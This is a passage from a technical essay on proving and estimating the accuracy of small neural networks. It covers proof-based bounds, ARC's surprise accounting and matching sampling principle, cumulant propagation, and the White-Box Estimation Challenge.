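The effect of order on attention shows how much stricter this is. Removing that effect hardly changes accuracy, but the position-dependent parts of the attention scores average 0.31 in size, while the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.236. On the list 50, 10, 49, 49, suppose the worst order lowers the score of 50 by 0.31 and raises both scores of 49 by 0.31. The difference shrinks to 0.616, and the share of attention on 50 falls from 63% to 48%. A program that doesn't keep track of order would then have to count the list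 as wrong in every order.

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits to look up for each of the $64^4$ lists, or $2^{30}$ values. The cubic proof reduces the network to three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which hold 12,800 values, or about $2^{14}$.

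This is a huge reduction compared with a list of all outputs, but not compared with the weights. The network has only 8,320 parameters, fewer than the number of values the cubic proof leaves unexplained. Even the strategies that leave the fewest values unexplained leave $2^{12}$, about half the number of parameters.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies on all 151 networks: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Without the extra knowledge about the network, the shorter computations often gave bounds near zero.

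They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. The strongest pattern in a network's attention table is on average 620 times as strong as the next, but this ratio varies between networks. The higher it is, the more accurate it is to describe attention by one pattern. For one group of strategies, the bound, as a share of true accuracy, followed the line

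$$0.44+0.00020\times\text{ratio}$$

An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio (130 across the networks) therefore goes with an increase of about 2.6 percentage points in the bound. The line accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound, and for 22% to 42% in the networks trained on longer lists. This supports the link between faithfulness and tightness, although other differences between the networks also matter.

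Across all strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding guarantee a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter description usually loses some detail, and the proof has to assume the worst case for whatever is missing. A low bound from a very short proof may therefore reflect better understanding than a high bound from a long one, so proofs are easiest to compare when either their lengths or their bounds are equal.

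### How small errors add up

Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 2 points, and ten unexplained parts can each change the lead by 0.3 in either direction. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel. They overcome the lead only if at least nine of the ten go against the right answer, which happens in 11 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 1%. But a proof that includes only the size of each change, and not its direction, has to subtract all ten, for a total of 3 points. This is more than the lead, so the proof can't certify the answer for any input.

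Multiplication makes the problem worse. The max-of-four network's attention table is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and asked how much the remaining parts, multiplied together, could change the difference between two attention scores. For the network they studied most closely, the true maximum is just under 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 from one number to the next, so the error is only about a quarter of a step. Cheaper calculations give much higher limits:

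| Method | Limit on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Combine limits for two partial products, after removing two patterns from each matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Combine limits matrix by matrix, without multiplying any of them | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

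The last limit, 97 steps, is useless because all the scores from 0 to 63 span only 63 steps. It comes from the method behind the quadratic treatment of attention. If the error can be as large as 14 steps, the program can prove that a competitor gets less attention than the largest number only if the competitor is at least 15 below it. By the formula for gaps, this is true of about 37% of lists. The average bound for that strategy is 31.6%, so the inflated 14-step limit alone can account for most of the loss.

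The leftover matrices look like noise, and their errors largely cancel when the program multiplies them. Gross and colleagues found no shorter argument that the errors must cancel, and suspect that none exists for many networks. They suggest considering the typical case instead of the worst case, though the result would no longer be certain.

### Proofs for groups and modular addition

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine elements of a group. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network is given two rearrangements and has to output the single one that has the same effect as applying both in succession. Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks by matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues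 by sets of rearrangements, called cosets, that a neuron responds to in the same way.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both observations. Many neurons' weights come from a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and each rearrangement only shuffles the vectors within the set. The team used this structure to prove a lower bound on accuracy.

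1. The program builds an idealised network that has exactly this structure.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it computes a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

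Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For most of the others, the bound was zero. Many of those networks did not fit the explanation. For example, some lacked some of the expected pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks that did fit, the average bound was 91.7%.

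A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues found the cosets in all their networks, so the zero bound doesn't show that the coset explanation is false. The bound is zero because the explanation leaves many weights undetermined and the program has to assume the worst case for them. Stander and colleagues' causal experiments hadn't revealed this gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that cannot work by cosets, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

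Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These networks represent numbers as angles. Earlier analyses showed that the feedforward layer doubles an angle, but established it only by running every input. Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons do it. For an angle $\theta$ and a possible answer with angle $\gamma$, the layer approximates the integral

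$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta+\phi)\big)\cos(\gamma+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac23\cos(2\theta-\gamma)$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. The right-hand side is largest when the answer's angle is twice the input angle.

The explanation also gives a limit on the error. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ whose height is set at its centre is off by at most $w^2/2$. A hundred equal rectangles would be off by at most about 0.2 in total, while the integral has an average size of about 0.42. The trained network's rectangles are uneven, but a program can still add up their error limits in one pass over the neurons, without trying all pairs of inputs. This limits the error in the output of one layer, which is a weaker guarantee than one about the whole network's accuracy.

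### Attempts to reach larger models

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a crosscoder could supply the explanation automatically. A crosscoder is a trained model that describes another network's activations, in many layers at once, as combinations of shared features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

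$$\varepsilon_{l}\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is the most the layer can magnify an existing difference, and $e_l$ is the new error at that layer. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. A training penalty raised this share to 60% and left the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations almost as accurate. Even so, current crosscoders give a meaningful bound only for a single feedforward layer.

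The same inequality suggests why a proof would be hard for the 432-parameter recurrent network. Suppose each of its ten steps added an error of 0.01. The bound on the total error would be 0.1 if no step could magnify earlier errors, but $0.01\times(2^{10}-1)$, or about 10, if every step could double them. A useful bound would require showing that the network rarely magnifies errors in the directions that affect its answer.

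Another option is to make the network easier to prove things about. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a symbolic program and uses an automatic solver to verify the resulting circuit on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the modified model and does not guarantee anything about the original GPT-2.

### What a proof of accuracy leaves open

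Each bound applies to a stated distribution of inputs, which for the max-of-four network makes all lists equally likely. Because the program checks groups of lists separately, it can give a bound for another distribution by weighting the groups differently, but that bound may be much lower. For example, if every list contained a number one less than its largest, a program that required a gap of at least 2 would prove nothing. A minor limitation is that the theorems assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to future work.

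A proof also doesn't show that the human description is the only correct one. Brute force gives the best possible bound without any description. Shorter proofs need some facts about the mechanism, but often fewer than a person would want to know. For example, a proof can use the dominant attention pattern without anyone noticing that its values rise with the size of the number. Two explanations with different intermediate steps could also lead to equally short proofs with the same bound. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also points out that neither these proofs nor a method by Hadad and colleagues, which finds parts of a network with guaranteed behaviour, identifies a unique correct circuit.

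Proofs are more useful for comparing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how someone arrived at it. Wu and colleagues point out that a tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound may only mean that whoever wrote the proof made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

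For the second-argmax networks, a lower bound alone would also not be enough to predict the accuracy. A proof that the 432-parameter network is right at least 90% of the time would be consistent with its measured accuracy of 95.3%, but also with 91% or 100%. Gross and colleagues expect upper bounds to be straightforward with their methods, but the two bounds would have to be close together to predict the measured figure. The analysis of the two-number network nearly does this with a short calculation, but nobody has found a comparably short one for ten numbers and 16 neurons.

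## Estimating accuracy from the weights

Proving a network's accuracy requires assuming the worst about everything the proof leaves unexplained. If we estimate the accuracy instead, we can assume that the unexplained parts behave typically and get much closer to the true figure, although the estimate may be too high or too low. ARC holds that explaining a trained network means estimating its loss mechanistically, by deducing it from the weights rather than averaging over sampled inputs. For the second-argmax networks, ARC estimates accuracy instead, which is closely related to the loss.

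ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a first look at its weights suggests an average output of 0. We run it on 100 inputs and it outputs 1 every time. A sampling estimate is then 1, because sampling treats the 100 inputs as representative of all 1,048,576. A mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.01%, because we have not yet found a reason in the weights for the other inputs to behave the same way. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the mechanistic estimate should rise to 1 only when someone supplies it.

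By this definition, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of the 432-parameter network's accuracy, since it follows from the network having ten possible answers, but it is a poor estimate. ARC grades estimates in two ways, one based on information and the other on the amount of computation required.

### Counting surprise in bits

An event that had probability $p$ beforehand carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise. A coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. Surprise accounting adds up the surprise from two sources:

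- **The explanation itself.** The analyst checked something about the weights, and the result could easily have been different.
- **The accuracy, given the explanation.** The network's actual accuracy may still be unexpected, even after allowing for the estimate's uncertainty.

An estimate of 50% for the 10-parameter network requires no checks, so it has no surprise of the first kind, but it leaves the near-perfect accuracy a complete surprise. ARC's analysis of the six linear regions does the reverse:

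| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which works for any weights | 0 |
| Check the signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Derive the form of the linear regions | 0 |
| Check which of two coefficients is larger in 4 regions | 4 |
| Check that two coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in 2 regions | 22 |
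| Compare the estimate with the measured accuracy | about 0 |

We count 1 bit for a check with two equally likely results. Agreement to 1 part in $2^{11}$ would happen by chance about once in $2^{11}$ attempts, so we count 11 bits for it in each of the two regions. The total is $14+4+22=40$ bits, or 36 without the four comparisons that repeat the size checks.

ARC calls a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. If one random setting of the weights in $2^k$ does as well as the trained one, selecting it takes about $k$ bits. ARC didn't measure this number, but judges that 40 bits plausibly matches it, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. A rough calculation supports this. If we choose the ten weights at random and treat the checks as independent, they all succeed about once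 in $2^{36}$ attempts, which corresponds to 36 bits. Swapping the two neurons gives a second arrangement that works equally well, which reduces the figure to 35 bits.

When the coincidences in an explanation add up to the same number of bits as the weights hold, training had to arrange every one of them. If an explanation of this network listed 400 bits of coincidences, training could not have arranged them all separately, because the ten weights hold only 320 bits at 32 bits each. Some coincidences would have to follow from others, and the explanation would lack that connection.

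Checking regions one at a time would cause this problem in a deeper network, because each additional step can multiply the number of regions but adds only one readout weight per neuron.

The count requires some judgement about which results were equally likely beforehand. Changing such a probability by a factor of two changes the total by only 1 bit, which hardly matters for a total of 40. For a larger network, it may be harder to work out how many bits of optimisation the training supplied. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit.

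### What sampling costs

ARC increasingly relies on the other test, which compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. For the 432-parameter network, each of the ten steps takes $16+256$ multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), and the readout takes 160. One run therefore takes 2,880 multiply-adds, not counting drawing the numbers and finding the right answer.

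With true accuracy $p$ and $N$ sampled sequences, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At $p=0.953$ this gives:

| Sampled sequences | Standard error in percentage points | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2,880 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 288,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 28.8 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 2.88 billion |

The mechanistic estimate of 10% is off by 85 points, so even a single sampled sequence gives a better estimate on average. Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes little compute. But 28.8 million multiply-adds is about 67,000 per weight, enough for a mechanistic method to do a lot of analysis.

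Mechanistic estimates have a clearer advantage over sampling when errors are rare. The 10-parameter network gets 1 in 13,000 inputs wrong. Measuring that rate by sampling to within about 10% of its value takes around 1.3 million inputs. At 16 multiply-adds per input, that is about 21 million multiply-adds, while ARC's estimate took only a handful of operations.

### ARC's open challenge

ARC challenges researchers to design a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider this a major research breakthrough, and thinks the same of doing it for most of the larger AlgZoo networks.

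A single network can't provide a fair test, because a program that prints 95.3% would have almost no error and use almost no compute. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

The invented two-number network never makes a mistake. Changing one of its recurrent weights from 1.5 to 1.6 moves the line where its answer switches for positive $x_0$ from $x_1=x_0$ to $x_1=1.05\,x_0$, which raises the error rate to about 0.39%. A calculation that compares the coefficients gives this new error rate without adjustment, while a program that always prints 100% as its accuracy estimate is off by about 0.39 points.

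Adding noise to one network takes less compute than training many networks with different random seeds, though ARC considers the latter a better test. All the noisy copies come from the same network, so a method could do well on them by relying on that network's peculiarities. Someone could also measure the accuracy of a few thousand noisy copies by sampling and fit a formula to the results. The formula might score well without being derived from the network's structure, so a good score alone doesn't show that a method is mechanistic.

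ARC tested its estimates on noisy copies of the 32-parameter network and found them roughly as efficient as sampling. Sampling is hard to match on this network because one run takes only 72 multiply-adds, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of 0.12 percentage points with only 720,000 multiply-adds.

ARC expects that a solution for the 432-parameter network would have to both recognise what individual neurons hold, as with the five partly explained ones, and check cases by brute force after using symmetries to reduce their number. An algorithm would have to do most of this work. In January 2026 ARC had no such method.

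### The matching sampling principle

ARC's reason for expecting a solution is a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, for any kind of network there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling at every computing budget, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. If sampling would use $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, the method may take about as long as those runs, and it must satisfy

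$$(\text{estimate}-\text{true average})^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}$$

where Var is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. For the accuracy of the 432-parameter network with a budget of 10,000 samples, the right-hand side is $0.0448/10{,}000$, which is the square of the 0.21 points in the table.

In this version, the "explanation" could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into two parts and requires the method to estimate the average over one part for randomly chosen values of the other. With ten numbers, for example, the method might have to estimate the accuracy for sequences that begin with 0.73, and then for sequences that begin with −1.2, so a stored figure of 95.3% would be little help.

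The argument for the principle is that a discrepancy too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, a simple analysis suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true rate is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. If the difference comes from gates that share inputs, the explanation can include the resulting correlations. If instead only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation only needs to list those bits, and the method can check the 1,024 cases directly.

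The second case also shows why ARC claims only that mechanistic methods can match sampling. Even when a method uses only the bits that matter, 512 checks cover just half of the cases. It has to guess the rest, and its squared error is only somewhat lower than that of 512 random samples. ARC expects larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

These examples make the principle plausible but are far from a proof. The principle would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies. Even if the principle is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which an algorithm builds the explanation during training, in about the same time as the training takes.

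ARC hopes to use such methods to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, observing it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew that the events were independent could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

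### Passing cumulants through a random network

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on feedforward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

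Instead of individual inputs, it follows a summary of how the neurons' values are distributed. The summary consists of *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The method, called cumulant propagation, has four steps:

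1. **Start with the inputs.** Their means are 0, their variances are 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **Multiply by the weights.** If $\mu$ holds the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances, the new ones are $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$. For cumulants of order $k$, the matrix is applied $k$ times.
3. **Apply ReLU.** The method approximates ReLU by polynomials that fit best for a Gaussian with the neuron's mean and variance. A formula then gives the new cumulants as a sum with infinitely many terms, and the method keeps only some of them.
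4. **Repeat for each layer.** The first-order cumulants of the output are the estimate.

The handcrafted network for two numbers is small enough to try this by hand. After the first step, its two neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. Each has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and a variance of 0.341. Their covariance is $0-0.399^2\approx-0.159$, because one of them is always zero. At the second step the plus neuron receives the second neuron minus the first, plus $x_1$. The means cancel, and the variance is

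$$0.341+0.341+2\times0.159+1=2.00$$

A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 has an average of $0.399\times\sqrt2\approx0.564$ after ReLU, which is the estimate for the plus neuron. The estimate is exact because the neuron's input, $x_1-x_0$, is Gaussian. Ignoring the covariance would have given a variance of 1.68 and an estimate of 0.517, about 8% too low.

In most networks the inputs to ReLU are not exactly Gaussian, so one must choose a maximum order $K$ of cumulants to keep. In a random network with $n$ neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, so terms containing its higher powers quickly become negligible. A neuron's own variance does not shrink this way, so Wu and colleagues separately treat terms in which the same neuron occurs several times, and for odd orders they keep one extra number from the next order. With these two adjustments,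 the squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. Without them, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, because one run through a network of width $n$ takes about $n^2$ operations per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their most efficient version takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and it applies only when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most about $1/n^2$. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments.

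In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, cumulant propagation was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers of the same width, it was mostly 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases over 100 times. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current implementation, some operations that make up a small part of the count take most of the running time, so the gain in seconds is different.

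The method also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output neuron's value exceeds 3, with a budget of roughly 5,700 samples. At that budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation kept its relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

### A contest on deeper networks

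To improve on these results for deep networks, ARC set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. Participants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron for Gaussian inputs. The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum share of one half. Participants may use any method, including sampling.

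In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The budget of $2.72\times10^{11}$ operations was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs, counting a multiply-add as two operations. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

Some of these variations choose their inputs much more carefully than random sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of directions spread evenly over a sphere, together with faster matrix multiplication, and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. This method still counts as sampling in ARC's sense because it runs chosen inputs through the network and averages the results.

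*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by another participant, summarises the published entries with the help of a language model. In the most interesting mechanistic entry, a group called Team Puffi kept a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. The group reported 77% less squared error than with ARC's third-order method, but still about eight times as much as with evenly spread inputs. Mechanistic analysis also helped to improve sampling. In another entry, the group used a mechanistic calculation of the first nine layers to correct a sampled estimate, which lowered the final error by about 18%.

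Participants reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover only a small part of the field. The original version of the census mentions a participant who found 864 submissions with better scores than their own, nearly all undocumented. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the first-phase entries on new networks when it announced the second phase.

The first-phase result is roughly what one would expect from the earlier experiments. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most $c_K(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, where $c_K$ depends only on the order $K$. The ratio $L/n$ was eight times as high in the first phase as in the four-layer experiment where the method did well:

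| Network | Layers or steps $L$ | Width $n$ | $L/n$ | $(L/n)^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer experiment | 4 | 256 | 1/64 | 0.000004 |
| Contest, first phase | 32 | 256 | 1/8 | 0.002 |
| Contest, second phase | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 | 0.000004 |
| 432-parameter network | 10 | 16 | 5/8 | 0.24 |

AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, to give cumulant methods a better chance. The ratio of width to depth is again the same as in the four-layer experiment, although AIcrowd still expects 16 layers to be a challenge. If sampling wins again, the result will be stronger evidence against current cumulant methods than the first phase was.

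Besides high scores, ARC also wants the contest to produce a better understanding of estimation from weights. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer separate prizes for the methods that most improve this understanding. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code written by a language model.

### Why a trained recurrent network is harder

The last row of the table is only a rough comparison, because the conjecture is about random feedforward networks. But it shows one reason cumulant propagation would struggle with the 432-parameter network, which has only 16 neurons. Cumulants work best when each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, since such a sum is close to Gaussian. Neuron 4, which detects a new maximum, has only three sizeable inputs. Its output after the ReLU is zero at nearly eight of the ten steps on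 average. Wu and colleagues found that including higher orders can even make the estimate worse in small networks.

Computation is not the main obstacle at this size. Sixteen neurons have only 816 distinct third-order cumulants, and multiplying them by the recurrent matrix over ten steps takes about 2 million multiply-adds, even without using their symmetry. Sampling would use that much computation on fewer than 700 sequences.

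A recurrent network also reuses its weights, so its hidden state already depends on the matrix that will transform it next. Each layer of a random feedforward network instead has new weights that are independent of everything before it. If the recurrent matrix stretches one direction more than others, repeated steps can make that direction dominate, as Keane found for sequences that end in a new maximum. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random feedforward ones, because reused weights make interesting structure far more likely to arise by chance.

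Training selects weights for which particular combinations of neurons cancel, such as the four terms that give neuron 1 its leave-one-out maximum. Treating the weights as typical random numbers gives no reason to expect such cancellations. ARC points out that in networks with a trained layer, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest, so dropping the higher ones could remove the most important ones.

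Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this difficulty when they used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the method's guarantees no longer apply once training has changed the weights. They suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part and a random part, but leave the details to future work.

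Finally, accuracy is more complicated than an average output because it depends on both the network's logits and which input was the second-largest. A method for estimating it would therefore have to track how the hidden state relates to all ten inputs. Wu and colleagues expect that their approach can often be adapted, with additional work, to losses that depend on the input.

### Whether the explanations can be found

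ARC has also developed estimates that compete with sampling for several problems that don't involve a trained network. These include estimating the share of a sphere that satisfies many random inequalities at once and the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. The results support the idea that deduction can compete with sampling, but they don't show how to find an explanation of a trained network.

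In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written on his return as ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano says he thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists usually assume. He gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. Gradient descent finds a network's weights, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanation. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

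David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, raised a more specific doubt in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. An explanation has limited space, so the search for one needs a way to choose which features of the network to include. Matolcsi considers this problem crucial and extremely hard, and writes that "we don't know how to do it". The problem is mild for 16 neurons, because a method can keep every third-order cumulant. For 10,000 neurons there are more than 160 billion third-order cumulants, and it may be impossible to recognise in advance the few that matter.

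The objection may no longer apply to all of ARC's work. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that much of what ARC now considers central is missing from its earlier public overviews, including Matolcsi's. Still, the successes with random networks don't resolve the objection, because the method needs no explanation of those networks beyond their weights.

### Estimates that people cannot read

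A method could meet ARC's challenge without helping people understand how the network finds the second-largest number, and ARC accepts this. It expects explanations of large networks to be written in a formal language for an algorithm, rather than a person, to read. It also expects them to be as long as the networks and perhaps as incomprehensible. ARC therefore describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

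For one layer of 256 neurons, cumulant propagation uses 33,152 numbers for the means, variances and covariances alone. These can give an excellent estimate of the average output, but someone who looked through them probably wouldn't learn much about what the layer does. For the 432-parameter network, by contrast, people can say what five of the neurons hold but cannot calculate the network's accuracy from that.

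Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to predict errors, nobody needs to read it. The calculation for two numbers gives an error rate of 1 in 13,000 for standard Gaussian inputs and about 1 in 70 when the inputs have a mean of 100. A computer could produce both figures without anyone knowing about the plus and minus neurons. ARC wants this kind of prediction for larger systems, where dangerous inputs may be rare in testing and common later.

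An unreadable explanation is much less useful for learning the algorithm or improving on it. ARC designed its handcrafted networks after people had recognised patterns in the trained weights, such as the leave-one-out maxima. It seems unlikely that anyone would have got the same idea from a table of cumulants.
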